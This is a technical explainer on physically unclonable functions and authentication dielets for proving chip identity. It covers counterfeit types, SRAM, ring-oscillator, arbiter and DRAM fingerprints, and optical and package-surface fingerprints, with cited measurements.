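# Physically unclonable functions and authentication dielets for proving the identity of electronic components

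## What a component's identity has to prove

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a physical structure, such as a small circuit or a patch of material, whose measured behaviour depends on random manufacturing differences that are hard to reproduce. Even two chips of the same design, cut from the same silicon wafer, differ slightly in the speed of their wires and transistors. A PUF turns such differences into a string of bits that identifies the individual chip. An authentication dielet is a separate chip, about 0.1 mm square, that a manufacturer places in the package of a larger component to identify it. The dielet answers a cryptographic challenge when someone holds a reader close to it. With either technology, the recipient of a component can compare it with a record that its maker created earlier.

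Components need a provable identity because they pass through many hands. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*, a presentation of work for the US defence research agency DARPA, give the example of a single Joint Strike Fighter component that changes hands 15 times before installation. They call a documented chain of custody unworkable in such cases. Electrical testing is not an adequate substitute. Akhoundov, in the *2025 Annual Report* of ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts, counted 748 parts reported that year. Among the suspect counterfeits, 24% had passed electrical tests and 12% had failed them. Akhoundov thinks the real share of passes is higher, since reporters often leave out tests that a part passed. Because ERAI receives only what distributors and laboratories choose to report, its figures are better evidence of how counterfeits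 escape detection than of how many exist.

### How a part can be false

The DARPA classification by Bernstein and colleagues sorts false parts by who made them. A counterfeit is a part from the original manufacturer that is presented as new although its performance and reliability are doubtful. A clone comes from another maker, who may have designed it to mimic the original. The US Commerce Department's 2010 definition also counts unauthorised copies as counterfeits. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* (2013) quotes that definition with approval but acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. The DARPA classification is more useful for authentication because it separates parts with a genuine die (the piece of silicon inside the package) from parts without one.

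Recycled chips are the most common counterfeits with a genuine die. Counterfeiters remove them from scrapped circuit boards under high heat, wash and sand them, and sell them as new. They often also remark the chips, replacing the printed marking so that a commercial-grade chip passes for a military-grade one. In *Anti-Counterfeit Techniques*, Guin, Forte and Tehranipoor (2013) cited reports that recycled and remarked parts together made up over 80% of known counterfeits. Some genuine dies are diverted before they reach a customer. A part that failed its factory test may be secretly removed and sold instead of shredded, and a contract factory may make more chips than its client ordered, understate its yield and sell the surplus, often without the usual tests.

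A cloner works from stolen design files or takes a real chip apart to recover the design. The copy may be of poor quality, or may contain functions that the original lacked. Someone with access to the design or the factory can also alter a legitimate product by adding a backdoor or a circuit that disables the chip at a chosen moment.

The remaining case is a part that is new, unaltered and correctly labelled but in the wrong hands, such as a smuggled AI accelerator. DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), which announced the agency's dielet program, lists the closely related case of components covertly repackaged for unauthorised applications.

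### Five claims that one check can blur together

Concluding that a component is genuine because it passed a check means accepting five claims, which need different evidence. In the table, "enrol" means to take a first trusted measurement of a part and store it for later comparison.

| Claim | Does a fingerprint support it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The maker enrolled this die | Yes | The reading matches a record that no other die should match |
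| This package still holds that die | In part | An on-chip fingerprint shows that the die is present, but not that the package is the original; a tag on a package can move to another part |
| Nobody has used the part before | No | A worn die still matches its record |
| The design contains no malicious changes | No | A die that someone altered before enrolment enters the record with its alteration |
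| The part is where its owner says | No | A correct response can travel over a network from anywhere |

A match proves a component's identity only if the record is trustworthy and nobody can predict or copy the fingerprint. Guin and colleagues credit PUFs with catching clones, overproduced parts and remarked parts, but catching each of these depends heavily on the record. A clone's silicon has its own random differences, so the clone has its own fingerprint, which is missing from the maker's database. A surplus chip's fingerprint is also missing, provided that the factory that made the chip does not also run the enrolment. A dishonest factory with write access to the database can enrol as many chips as it likes without copying a fingerprint. A match exposes remarking only if the record states the grade at which the maker sold the die.

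Guin and colleagues do not list recycled, defective or tampered parts among those that PUFs catch. The omission of recycled parts matters most because they make up a large share of counterfeits. Designers want a PUF's fingerprint to stay the same through years of heat and wear, so it doesn't reveal whether a chip has been used. Detecting use takes another device on the chip. One that Guin and colleagues describe is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a steady rate. The rate slows as the transistors age, so comparing it with a reference on the same chip gives a rough measure of wear. Another device counts clock cycles and writes the total into one-time-programmable memory, which a recycler cannot erase. Whether a PUF can expose defective parts depends largely on when the maker enrols its chips. Rejects have no record if the maker enrols chips only after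 they pass the final test, but a maker that enrols them earlier would have to remove the rejects from its records.

The claim about the package is older than the chips. Pappu's *Physical One-Way Functions* reproduces a list of requirements for tags on weapons under arms control treaties, one of which is that nobody can move a tag from one weapon to another without the monitoring party's knowledge. Herder, Yu and colleagues, in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*, apply the same idea to computers. If a detachable optical token identifies processor A, somebody can unplug it and attach it to processor B, which will then pass as A. Their remedy is to build the fingerprint into the processor's silicon. This binds the identity to the die but does not show what has happened to everything around it, including its packaging and any neighbouring dies.

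### Marks, keys and fingerprints

The simplest identity is a serial number, printed on the package or written into the chip. Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002) observe in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* that an embedded identifier can identify a chip but cannot authenticate it. A counterfeiter can read the number from one genuine chip and write it into a thousand others, all of which will match the maker's list. A maker that logs every inquiry might notice the same number in two cities, but it could not tell from the number which chip is the original. Guin and colleagues accordingly rate electronic chip IDs high for uniqueness and low for tamper resistance.

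A chip with a secret key can prove its identity without revealing the key to an eavesdropper. The maker stores a different secret number in each chip, in fuses or memory, and keeps a copy. To check a chip, the maker's server sends it a random number. The chip encrypts that number with its key and returns the result, and the server does the same calculation and compares the two results. The method is sound as long as the key stays secret, but that is expensive to guarantee when an attacker can get hold of the chip. Gassend and colleagues mention two ways to extract the key: opening the package and removing layers of the chip, or measuring the power the chip draws while it calculates. Because the key is an assigned number, anyone who obtains it, including an insider at the factory, can put it into a second chip.

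A physical fingerprint comes from random differences in the chip itself, which the chip measures whenever it needs them, so nobody assigns the identity. According to Herder and colleagues, this means the chip needs no specially manufactured memory, has less need for tamper protection that must stay powered, and holds no secret in digital form while it is off. They also argue that an attacker who cuts into the chip is likely to disturb the properties that produce the secret. That argument was plausible but had little support when Armknecht, Maes and colleagues reviewed the field in *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions*. They found that nobody had tested tamper evidence in practice for PUFs made from a chip's ordinary circuits. A drawback of fingerprints is that, unlike stored keys, they do not read out identically every time. The measurement varies with temperature,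 supply voltage and age, so a system that needs exact bits must correct the errors.

None of this helps with a chip that left the factory without being enrolled. Akhoundov classed 60% of the parts reported in 2025 as obsolete, and manufacturers cannot add a fingerprint circuit to parts they have already made. Guin and colleagues see package markings as the only option for old stock.

### Challenges, responses and the two kinds of PUF

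In all of these schemes, the *challenge* is the input sent to a device, and the *response* is the answer it returns. A recorded challenge and its response form a *challenge-response pair*. Herder and colleagues write the relation as r = f(c), where f stands for the hidden physical details of one particular device. *Enrolment* is the first trusted measurement, during which the maker records some pairs or derives a key. The *verifier* is the person or server that later decides whether a part is the enrolled one. *DUFT* (2026), a proposal for authenticating devices by their memory cells, describes the basic procedure, in which the verifier picks a challenge from its database, sends it to the device and compares the response with the stored one.

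The verifier must use a new challenge each time. If it repeats one, someone who recorded the earlier response can replay it without possessing the chip, so the response is no better evidence of identity than a serial number. Gassend and colleagues therefore require the verifier to use each challenge-response pair only once and to keep the unused pairs secret. If a database holds 10,000 pairs and each check uses 100, the database is empty after 100 checks, and the owner must then bring the chip back to the authority for new measurements.

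How a PUF can be used depends on how many challenges it accepts. A *strong PUF* accepts so many that an attacker with temporary access could not record all the responses, so a verifier can send challenges openly and never reuse one. A *weak PUF* accepts few challenges, sometimes only one. For example, the only challenge for a memory chip's start-up pattern is to switch the power on. Since anyone who learns that single response can imitate the device, the response must stay inside the chip, where it usually becomes a secret key. The chip can then encrypt fresh random numbers with that key as it would with a stored one, so a weak PUF replaces only the storage of the key.

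The labels "strong" and "weak" mislead many newcomers. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues stress in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* that neither word is a judgement of quality, and the survey *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) bases the distinction only on the number of challenge-response pairs. Strong PUFs are actually the easier target for attackers who try to predict responses with software, because attackers can freely request responses from them.

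Physical tags are older than these terms. Herder and colleagues describe a Cold War proposal to spray nuclear weapons with light-reflecting particles so that inspectors could recognise each weapon by its pattern. Modern work began with Pappu's optical token, a piece of epoxy full of tiny glass spheres that scatters a laser beam into a speckled image. The token reached a wide scientific readership in 2002. In November of that year, Gassend and colleagues showed that delays in ordinary silicon circuits could serve a similar purpose without a laser or a separate token. In 2007, two groups, led by Guajardo and Holcomb, found that SRAM, the fast memory already present on most chips, could provide a fingerprint because its cells tend to settle into the same pattern of ones and zeros at each start-up. DARPA announced its SHIELD program in February 2014, and the resulting dielet relies on a stored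 256-bit key instead of a PUF.

### What "unclonable" means

Gassend and colleagues called their invention a physical random function but used the abbreviation PUF, from "physical unclonable function", partly because it was easier to pronounce. "Unclonable" refers to a property they named manufacturer resistance. Even the company that owns the masks and runs the production line cannot make two identical devices with realistic effort, because the differences between devices are too small for the process to control. A buyer therefore has to trust the manufacturer less than with a stored key, which the manufacturer could write to two devices.

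Two chips might still match by accident. Armknecht and colleagues calculated the odds for a 255-bit SRAM fingerprint. They cautiously assumed that two chips differ in 40% of their bits on average, that 12% of a chip's bits flip between readings, and that the system can correct up to 59 wrong bits. The chance that the underlying patterns of two given chips differ in 50 bits or fewer is then about 2.7 in a trillion, and even such a pair would yield the same corrected output only 11% of the time. A production run of a million chips contains about 500 billion pairs, so on the same assumptions it would include about one such near-match, which is a reason to use longer fingerprints for large populations.

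Armknecht and colleagues use "unclonable" to rule out only physical copies, not mathematical clones, which reproduce the responses without reproducing the object. A program that has learned to predict a strong PUF is a mathematical clone, and Rührmair and colleagues point out that anyone who has the program can duplicate and distribute it at will. In 2002 Gassend and colleagues expected such a "virtual counterfeit" to be very hard to build, because it would require knowing the delays inside the chip to within 0.01%. By the time Armknecht and colleagues wrote, researchers had learned to predict simple delay circuits from a fairly small number of recorded challenge-response pairs.

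An attacker who cannot choose a chip's random differences during manufacture may still be able to alter a second chip afterwards until it gives the same responses as the first. Rührmair and colleagues note that researchers had already reported ways of doing this for certain weak PUFs. Armknecht and colleagues offer no general proof that a PUF is safe against a determined adversary with a factory. They propose to rate a PUF by the resources needed for the best cloning attack found so far, as cryptographers do with ciphers, so the rating can fall whenever somebody finds an attack that needs fewer resources.

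## Fingerprints taken from a chip's own circuits

Most circuits that turn manufacturing differences into bits compare two identically designed parts, such as two transistors or two wires, and record the result. A comparison is steadier than an absolute measurement because heat or a dip in supply voltage affects both parts by about the same amount. Herder and colleagues point out that some noise remains and can change the result when the two parts are nearly equal.

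### SRAM: the value a cell takes at power-up

An SRAM cell stores one bit in two inverters, logic gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair has two stable states and stays in one until a write operation changes it.

At power-up, software has not yet written to the cell, and both inverters' outputs start low. Each inverter has a p-type transistor that pulls its output up and an n-type transistor that pulls it down. A transistor starts to conduct at its threshold voltage, and random variation makes the thresholds in the two inverters slightly different. According to Synopsys' *SRAM PUF*, a vendor's description of the technology, the p-type transistor that conducts first determines the cell's value. It raises its own inverter's output, which pushes the other inverter's output down. That low output then reinforces the high one.

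In most cells the mismatch is much larger than the electrical noise, so the cell starts with the same value nearly every time. In a few cells the thresholds almost match, and noise determines the starting value. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, describe each cell by its probability of starting as 1. Cells with a probability near 0 or 1 suit a fingerprint, and cells near one half suit a random-number generator. The maker sorts them at enrolment by switching the memory on repeatedly. If one cell starts as 1 in all of 100 power-ups, another in 2 and a third in 55, the maker can use the first two for the fingerprint and ignore the third.

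*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026), a survey of fingerprints that need no new hardware, describes a quicker test for high-volume production. The test writes 1 to every cell, cuts the power briefly and looks for cells that come back as 0. Those cells are so strongly biased toward 0 that the traces of the stored 1 could not keep them at 1.

The main attraction of SRAM is that most chips already contain it. Schrijen and van der Leest, in *Comparative analysis of SRAM memories used as PUF primitives*, tested seven types of memory from manufacturing generations between 180 and 65 nanometres. All seven gave usable fingerprints, although none had been designed for its start-up behaviour. In one type, though, only about 42% of cells started as 1, and this bias means a key of a given length needs more cells. Changing the final supply voltage by 10% made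 almost no difference to the fingerprints, because the cells settle during the first half of the voltage rise.

### Reading the pattern before software overwrites it

The start-up pattern survives only until something writes to the memory. On a small microcontroller, this is often the start-up code that prepares memory for a C program. The design in *Secure Authentication in Wireless IoT* (2026) therefore takes its fingerprint from addresses that this code does not write to. To get several readings, the chip repeatedly enters a deep sleep that cuts power to its main SRAM, then wakes up. Before each sleep, the firmware fills the memory with zeros so that the previous contents cannot influence the next reading.

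A program may reuse the memory afterwards. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) adds that the firmware must first overwrite the response so that no later program can read it.

Start-up values may not be readable at all on larger processors. Van Aubel and colleagues looked for them in AMD processors' vector registers, small stores that early software seldom needs. They first changed the Linux kernel to save the registers before using them, and found scraps of text left by the bootloader. They then read the registers from the bootloader, and found zeros and a fill pattern from the BIOS, the firmware that runs before it. Finally, they replaced the BIOS with an open-source version on a test board with an AMD E350 processor, but every register already held zero. They also removed the BIOS instructions that clear the processor's cache, but the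 cache was still wiped at start-up. The cells may well have tended toward individual start-up values, but no software could observe them.

The same team had more success with an older graphics card, Nvidia's GTX 295. A short program read almost all of the uninitialised shared memory, and the pattern was specific to each graphics processor. After a driver upgrade, large parts of the memory had been cleared, and a newer card gave no start-up data. Clearing memory is good practice because it stops one program from reading data left by another, but an owner who relies on undocumented access can lose the fingerprint in a routine update.

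Some designs avoid restarting the whole system. *DUFT* connects three separate SRAM chips to a Raspberry Pi and powers them from one of its general-purpose pins, so the computer can switch them off and on while it runs. The fingerprint then belongs to the added chips, which are as detachable as an optical token. Li and Merchant's Authenticache lowers the voltage of a processor's cache until some cells fail, then reads the pattern of failures from the cache's error-correcting logic. A response takes about 125 milliseconds, but the system must let software adjust the voltage.

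### Why many FPGAs need a substitute

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the owner configures after manufacture. FPGAs contain plenty of SRAM, but *The Butterfly PUF*, by Kumar, Guajardo and colleagues, explains that most of them force it into a known state at start-up. This erases each cell's preferred start-up value before the owner's circuit can read it.

Kumar and colleagues imitated the SRAM cell with two latches, storage elements that an FPGA's owner can configure. Each latch's output feeds the other's input. A control signal forces the latches into conflicting states, and when the signal is removed, the pair settles on 0 or 1 according to tiny differences in delay. The owner can repeat this at any time without switching off the power. A 128-bit key would take about 1,500 of these cells, because the scheme uses many bits to correct errors and compensate for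 imperfect randomness.

The connecting wires must match closely. If the layout makes one wire longer, the same side will tend to win on every chip, and the bit will identify the design instead of the device. In *A Fair and Comprehensive Large-Scale Analysis of Oscillation-Based PUFs for FPGAs*, Wild, Becker and Güneysu call this balanced wiring tricky to achieve and name the ring oscillator as the most popular source of keys on FPGAs.

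### Ring oscillators: counting and comparing

The ring oscillator that can reveal a recycled chip's wear can also supply a fingerprint. Its loop has an odd number of inverters, so the signal is inverted on each trip and keeps alternating between 0 and 1. How fast it alternates depends on the delays of the gates and wires in that particular loop. The chip counts the oscillations of two identically designed rings over a fixed time and outputs one bit that records which count is higher.

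*Physical Unclonable Functions (PUFs) and Secure Processors*, by Devadas, gives an example with three ring oscillators, A, B and C, running at 2,467, 2,453 and 2,519 MHz. We can add a fourth, D, at 2,471 MHz. Comparing a pair of rings gives a bit, which is 1 if the first ring is faster.

| Pair | Faster ring | Gap (MHz) | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 14 | 1 |
| A and C | C | 52 | 0 |
| A and D | D | 4 | 0 |
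| B and C | C | 66 | 0 |
| B and D | D | 18 | 0 |
| C and D | C | 48 | 1 |

If the chip warms up and A, B and C each slow by 20 MHz while D slows by 25 MHz, A runs at 2,447 MHz and D at 2,446 MHz, so the bit for A and D flips. The other five bits stay the same because their gaps are wider. Short counts can also cause errors. In a tenth of a microsecond, A and D complete about 246.7 and 247.1 oscillations at their original speeds, and the two counters may show the same number. Counting for longer separates them and averages out momentary noise, but it does not correct for a lasting change in temperature. Wild and colleagues chose 1.31 milliseconds for each measurement because longer runs helped only slightly.

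A designer can pair only rings whose frequencies are far apart. Maiti and Schaumont's *Improving the Quality of a Physical Unclonable Function Using Configurable Ring Oscillators* describes a ring that offers more frequencies to choose from in the same space. Three switches in the ring give eight slightly different loops within one logic block. At enrolment, the chip tries all eight settings on two neighbouring blocks, and the maker records the setting with the widest frequency gap between them. In a 127-bit fingerprint, this reduced the number of bits flipped by changes in supply voltage from about 30 to 4.

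### How many bits a set of rings can give

With n rings there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four rings give six comparisons. Six independent bits would allow 64 results, but most of these are impossible. In the example, A is faster than B and D is faster than A, so D must be faster than B, and measuring that pair adds no information. All six bits follow from the order C, D, A, B. Four rings have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. If all orders are equally likely, the order provides log2(24), or about 4.6 bits.

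Comparing n rings can yield at most log2(n!) independent bits, where n! is the number of ways to order the rings. The limit is 133 bits for 35 rings, which allow 595 comparisons, and about 1,684 bits for 256 rings, which allow 32,640. A designer who counts comparisons will therefore greatly overestimate the key's strength. An attacker who learns some of the bits can also deduce others from them.

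Devadas recommends the cautious solution of using each ring only once. Four rings then give two bits, for example by comparing A with B and C with D. Other designs use the full speed order of the rings. Wild and colleagues sorted rings in groups of 16, and the order of each group gives at most about 44 bits. For each ring, they recorded how many of the earlier rings in its group were slower. In the example, this gives 0 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D. After the warming, D's number drops to 1 and the others stay the same. Writing the numbers in a Gray code, where consecutive numbers differ in a single bit, limits the error to one bit.

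All these figures assume that only chance decides which ring is faster. Maiti and Schaumont found that rings near the edges of their FPGAs tended to run slower than rings in the middle. If every chip shares this pattern, comparing an edge ring with a central ring gives nearly the same bit on all of them. To avoid this, they pack the rings closely and compare only neighbours, which they say limits n rings to n−1 independent bits. That count is slightly too high when comparisons share a ring. If ring 1 is faster than ring 2, then ring 2 is probably slow, and the chance that it is faster than ring 3 is one third instead of one half.

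Other circuits on the chip can also disturb the rings. Devadas's slides state that logic outside the rings needs no special placement. Wild and colleagues tested this on 100 FPGA boards by adding a circuit that only switched rapidly. With that circuit running, the chance that one ring in a group would run faster than another deviated from 50% by an average of 13 percentage points, up from 3. For adjacent rings, the deviation rose from 1.4 to 3.6 points. The test was deliberately extreme, and its power draw could shut down a board powered over USB. A maker that enrols a chip while nearby logic is idle may still get different bits when that logic is busy, so it has to retest the rings in every new design.

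The transient effect ring oscillator (TERO), a relative of the ring oscillator, was much less affected by the disturbing circuit. It consists of two cross-coupled branches that oscillate briefly before they settle, and the chip counts the oscillations. Its average bias stayed below one percentage point whether the disturbing circuit was on or off. The ordinary ring oscillator was more repeatable when the temperature changed, so the choice between them depends on whether the chip is more likely to be exposed to temperature changes or to interference from other circuits.

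### Arbiters: a race between two signals

An arbiter PUF also relies on delay, but it accepts a very large number of challenges. The circuit splits one rising signal into two copies and sends them along an upper and a lower track through a row of stages. Each stage has two multiplexers, switches that each pass on one of two inputs. If the challenge bit for a stage is 0, the signals stay on their own tracks, and if it is 1, they swap tracks. The challenge therefore determines which gates and wires each signal passes through. At the end, a latch called the arbiter outputs 1 if the signal on the upper track arrives first and 0 otherwise.

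An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has 2^64 possible challenges, and reading every response at a million challenges a second would take more than 500,000 years. This makes it a strong PUF, and it needs no encryption circuit on the chip. But software can predict its responses because the delays add up along each track.

Each race yields one bit. To get a longer response, a designer can build several copies of the circuit or run one copy repeatedly. Herder and colleagues describe a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag that runs one copy repeatedly, with a small circuit that expands one 64-bit challenge into a sequence of challenges, one for each race. The PUF and this small circuit together take up less than 0.02 square millimetres in an old 180-nanometre process. If the two signals arrive almost together, the latch may give either answer, as can happen with two rings of nearly equal frequency.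 The two tracks must also match in layout, which Maiti and Schaumont describe as difficult on an FPGA because the designer cannot control the wiring in detail.

### DRAM: four ways to expose differences

DRAM, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. To read a row, the memory controller connects the row's capacitors to wires called bitlines, which start at a midpoint voltage. Each capacitor shifts its bitline's voltage slightly up or down, and a sense amplifier drives it the rest of the way to 1 or 0. Because the charge leaks, the controller has to refresh every row regularly.

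In some DRAM chips, as in SRAM, the cells have a preferred value at power-up. Each reading of these start-up values requires a power cycle, which, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Security, and Reliability* (2021), means interrupting other programs or restarting the whole system.

**Retention failures.** The controller writes known values to a block of memory, stops refreshing it, waits, and checks which cells have lost their charge. One design in Li and Merchant's survey waited 120 seconds to obtain a 4,080-bit response. Another keeps the rest of the memory working during the wait by reading the rows that must survive, which restores their charge. Li and Merchant put the usual wait at one to six minutes, which they consider acceptable for setting up a device once but too slow for frequent checks.

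**Reduced-latency reads.** A controller normally pauses between opening a row and reading from it. If it cuts this pause short, the amplifiers have not finished and some bits come out wrong, though the cells keep their correct contents. *PUF-Phenotype* (2022) explains that the errors depend on the stored data as well as on manufacturing differences, so each check has to use the same data. *The DRAM Latency PUF* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method for checking ordinary DRAM while a system runs. *Memory-Centric Computing* (Yüksel, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method took 88.2 milliseconds in tests on 223 chips from all three major manufacturers. Li and Merchant rate it the most practical of the memory methods for run-time use if the platform lets software change the timing. Many devices ship with closed firmware that does not allow this.

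**Activating several rows at once.** If the controller opens a row, closes it and opens another much faster than the specification allows, some chips connect up to 32 rows to the same bitlines. Başer, Yüksel and colleagues filled half of these rows with ones and half with zeros (*In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation*, 2026). The opposing charges nearly cancel, which leaves each bitline close to its midpoint voltage. On some bitlines, small manufacturing differences then make the amplifier settle on the same value every time, while on others the value is random. The method worked on all 112 SK hynix chips tested but on none of the 32 chips from Samsung and Micron. The memory chips were ordinary, but the team issued the commands from an FPGA test rig instead of an ordinary controller. With two rows, a reading was only 5.75% faster than with the best earlier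 method.

DRAM's large address space offers many more challenges than a small SRAM's, but the number of challenges grows only in proportion to the number of cells, so DRAM is still a weak PUF by Herder and colleagues' definition. DRAM chips also usually come in their own packages, often on a removable module, so a match identifies only the memory.

### Choosing among them

For a new chip that needs a secret key, SRAM is the natural first choice because it takes little extra space and the designer can arrange for it to be read early. Wild and colleagues note that NXP had already built SRAM fingerprints into a commercial security chip. Ring oscillators or TERO circuits suit FPGAs whose memory is cleared and chips that must produce the fingerprint on demand. An arbiter makes sense mainly where a chip has no room for encryption, and only if the designer can counter software that predicts its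 responses. The DRAM methods are most useful for equipment already in service.

Any method that reads the fingerprint through software also depends on that software being secure. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or firmware may query the fingerprint repeatedly, change its voltage or timing, or replay an old response.

In the table, the entries on neighbouring logic for latch pairs, rings and TERO come from the tests by Kumar, Wild and their colleagues. The other entries in that column are inferences from how the circuits work.

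| Source | Extra circuitry | Use | Readable while the system runs? | Works on existing parts? | Effect of neighbouring logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up | None, if firmware can read the memory early | Weak | Usually not, as it needs a power cycle | Yes, unless the chip clears its memory first | Probably small, as cells settle during power-up |
| Cross-coupled latches | Latch pairs with matched wiring | Weak | Yes | On FPGAs | None found |
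| Ring oscillator | Rings, counters and a comparator | Weak | Yes | On FPGAs | Strong, but smaller for adjacent rings |
| TERO | Cross-coupled loops and counters | Weak | Yes | On FPGAs | Very small |
| Arbiter | Two matched tracks and a latch | Strong | Yes | On FPGAs, with difficulty | Could tip close races |
| DRAM start-up | None | Weak | No | On some DRAM chips | Small, as the logic is on another chip |
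| DRAM retention | None | Weak | Yes, in minutes | Yes, with control over refreshing | Mainly through heat |
| DRAM reduced latency | None | Weak | Yes, in under 0.1 seconds | Yes, with control over timing | Mainly through heat |
| DRAM multiple rows | A controller that can break the timing rules | Weak | Shown only on a test rig | On the SK hynix DDR4 chips tested | Mainly through heat |

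## Fingerprints taken from surfaces and materials

A camera can fingerprint a part that is unpowered, broken or still on its shipping reel, whereas a chip's circuits need power to produce a fingerprint. The camera records how the grains in a rough or cloudy material scatter light, in a pattern that depends on where each grain lies. However, the pattern usually comes from the package or a tag on it, so a match doesn't confirm what is inside.

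### Laser light through a scattering token

The epoxy token that Pappu and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2002 was 10 mm square and 2.5 mm thick, contained glass spheres 0.5 to 0.8 mm across, and cost about one cent in materials. When a red laser shines into the token, the spheres deflect the light many times before it leaves, so light reaches each point on a camera's sensor along many paths of different lengths. The waves make a bright spot where they arrive in step and cancel where they don't, which produces a grainy image called speckle.

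Lengthening a path by just half a wavelength, about 0.0003 mm, makes its wave cancel the others instead of reinforcing them. Tilting the laser slightly or moving a few spheres changes the paths by different amounts, which produces a different image.

Pappu and colleagues turned the image into bits with a Gabor transform, a set of filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and directions in each part of the image. The filters ignore overall brightness and the finest grain, and produce a string of 2,400 bits. The challenge is the position and angle of the laser, and the response is this string. Moving the token by 0.06 mm, or turning it by a tenth of a degree, gives an unrelated string. The token's face has room for about 28,000 such positions, and the laser can come from about 854,000 distinguishable directions, which makes roughly 24 billion challenges.

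An attacker would need only about 7 terabytes to store every response, but reading them all at ten images a second would take 75 years. *Polynomial Bounds for Learning Noisy Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (Albright, Gelfand and Dixon, 2023) still classes the token as a weak PUF. Each extra stage in an arbiter PUF doubles the number of challenges, while a bigger token or a more precise laser mount adds them much more slowly.

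Pappu and colleagues measured four tokens at 144 angles each. Unrelated responses differed in 50% of their bits on average. When the team handled the tokens and measured them again, 25% of the bits had changed. They set the limit for accepting a response at 41% differing bits. The curves they fitted to the data imply that, at this limit, a genuine token fails about 1% of the time and a wrong response passes about 0.3% of the time. A verifier can make both errors much rarer by using several angles, since each gives nearly independent information. The bits within one response are far from independent, and their statistics matched those of only 233 random bits.

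Much of the noise probably came from positioning. In *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues rebuilt the device with motors that moved the token, and only about 6% of the bits changed when the motors moved it away and back. In their set-up, about a quarter of the bits from the Gabor transform were independent, compared with 90% from another filter that tolerated noise equally well. Software can also correct some misplacement. *Quantifying the Sensitivity and Unclonability of Optical Physical Unclonable Functions* (2022) aligned each pair of speckle images before comparing them, because the Gabor bits were so sensitive to small shifts.

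### The surface a package already has

An object's own surface can replace a detachable token. Buchanan and colleagues reported in *Forgery* (2005) that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging already carry a fingerprint in the microscopic roughness of their surfaces. Their portable scanner swept a focused laser over the surface and, according to Scientific American, measured the scattered light at four angles. Dumé wrote in *Surfaces have built-in "fingerprints"* (2005) that the method might replace holograms, chips and special inks on passports and medicine boxes.

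Most chips come in a black plastic package with a similarly irregular surface. The packaging company places the die in a mould and forces a liquefied epoxy compound around it. At least three quarters of the compound is filler, such as crushed quartz or alumina, whose grains settle differently each time. The mould also imprints its own roughness on the package, which packages from the same mould partly share.

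In *COUNTERFOIL*, Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb built a checking system around this texture. The maker sticks a machine-readable label on the package and photographs a patch about 2 mm wide beside it. Software records the positions and appearance of several thousand small features, and the maker signs the record digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The buyer photographs the same patch, and software counts how many of the recorded features reappear in the right places. Copying the label onto another chip doesn't help a counterfeiter, because the texture beside it won't match the record.

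The team tried this on 92 memory chips of two types, with cameras costing $40 and $390. They enrolled each chip with one camera and checked it with another of the same model. When the false chips came from a different mould, they could choose a threshold that accepted every genuine chip and no false ones. Chips from the same mould were harder to tell apart. In the worst case, a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine chips also accepted 10% of the false ones. A counterfeiter would need the packaging company's own mould to exploit this, and Dhanuskodi and colleagues assume the company is honest.

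They also calculated that two packages from different moulds would match by accident with a probability of 5.6 in 10^36. This assumes that every feature has the same chance of matching and that matches are independent. If some patches of texture resemble each other, as patches from one mould do, accidental matches come in clusters and the true probability is higher, but a sample of 92 chips is too small to measure it.

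Liu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Chip-Surface Based Visual Authentication for Integrated Circuits*, asked whether ordinary scanners and phones capture enough detail to tell chips apart. They used a flatbed scanner to map the slope of a chip's surface at each point, and compared this map with one from a laboratory microscope. The correlation was about 0.53 for the same chip and at most 0.04 for different chips. They excluded areas with printed text because identical lettering makes different chips look alike.

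Their best practical method uses glossy points, tiny facets that flash and fade as a lamp moves. The operator fixes a tablet or phone above the chip and films the chip for a few seconds while moving the lamp. Software takes ten frames from the enrolled video and ten from the new one, compares the brightest points in all 100 pairs of frames and keeps the best score. One pair can score high by chance even when the chips are different, so the software sets the score to zero if a quarter or more of the pairs have no points in common. The record holds 100 to 200 coordinates per frame instead of millions of pixel values.

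The usual measure for such a system is the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine parts as often as it accepts false ones. The scores of matching and non-matching chips didn't overlap in the main test, so Liu and colleagues estimated this rate from fitted curves, getting 0.08% with one type of curve and 0.0003% with another. They filmed eight chips while designing the method and 36 more for a larger trial, which is too few to show how often rare errors occur.

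Wear can damage any surface fingerprint, and Dhanuskodi and colleagues simulated it by tumbling chips with silicon carbide grit in a rock tumbler. When a recycler sands off an old marking, however, the damage helps the buyer, because sanding also removes the enrolled texture. The surface check can therefore expose a remarked chip whose on-chip fingerprint would still match, but a used chip with an untouched surface will pass.

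### Patterns that the maker adds

A maker can add random material if the natural surface is too smooth or if it wants a pattern that is easier to read. In *Designing Physical Unclonable Functions From Optically Active Materials*, Klausen, Zhang and Stevens (2025) review inks that scatter light or glow, and value them because they can be examined without damaging the product. *A Novel Anti-Counterfeiting Technology for Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes one such ink, which contains silicon nanoparticles. An inkjet printer puts dots of it about 0.05 mm across on the protective layer on the back of a chip, and the ink and layer then harden together over two hours at 140 °C. An automated camera can distinguish more than a million patterns.

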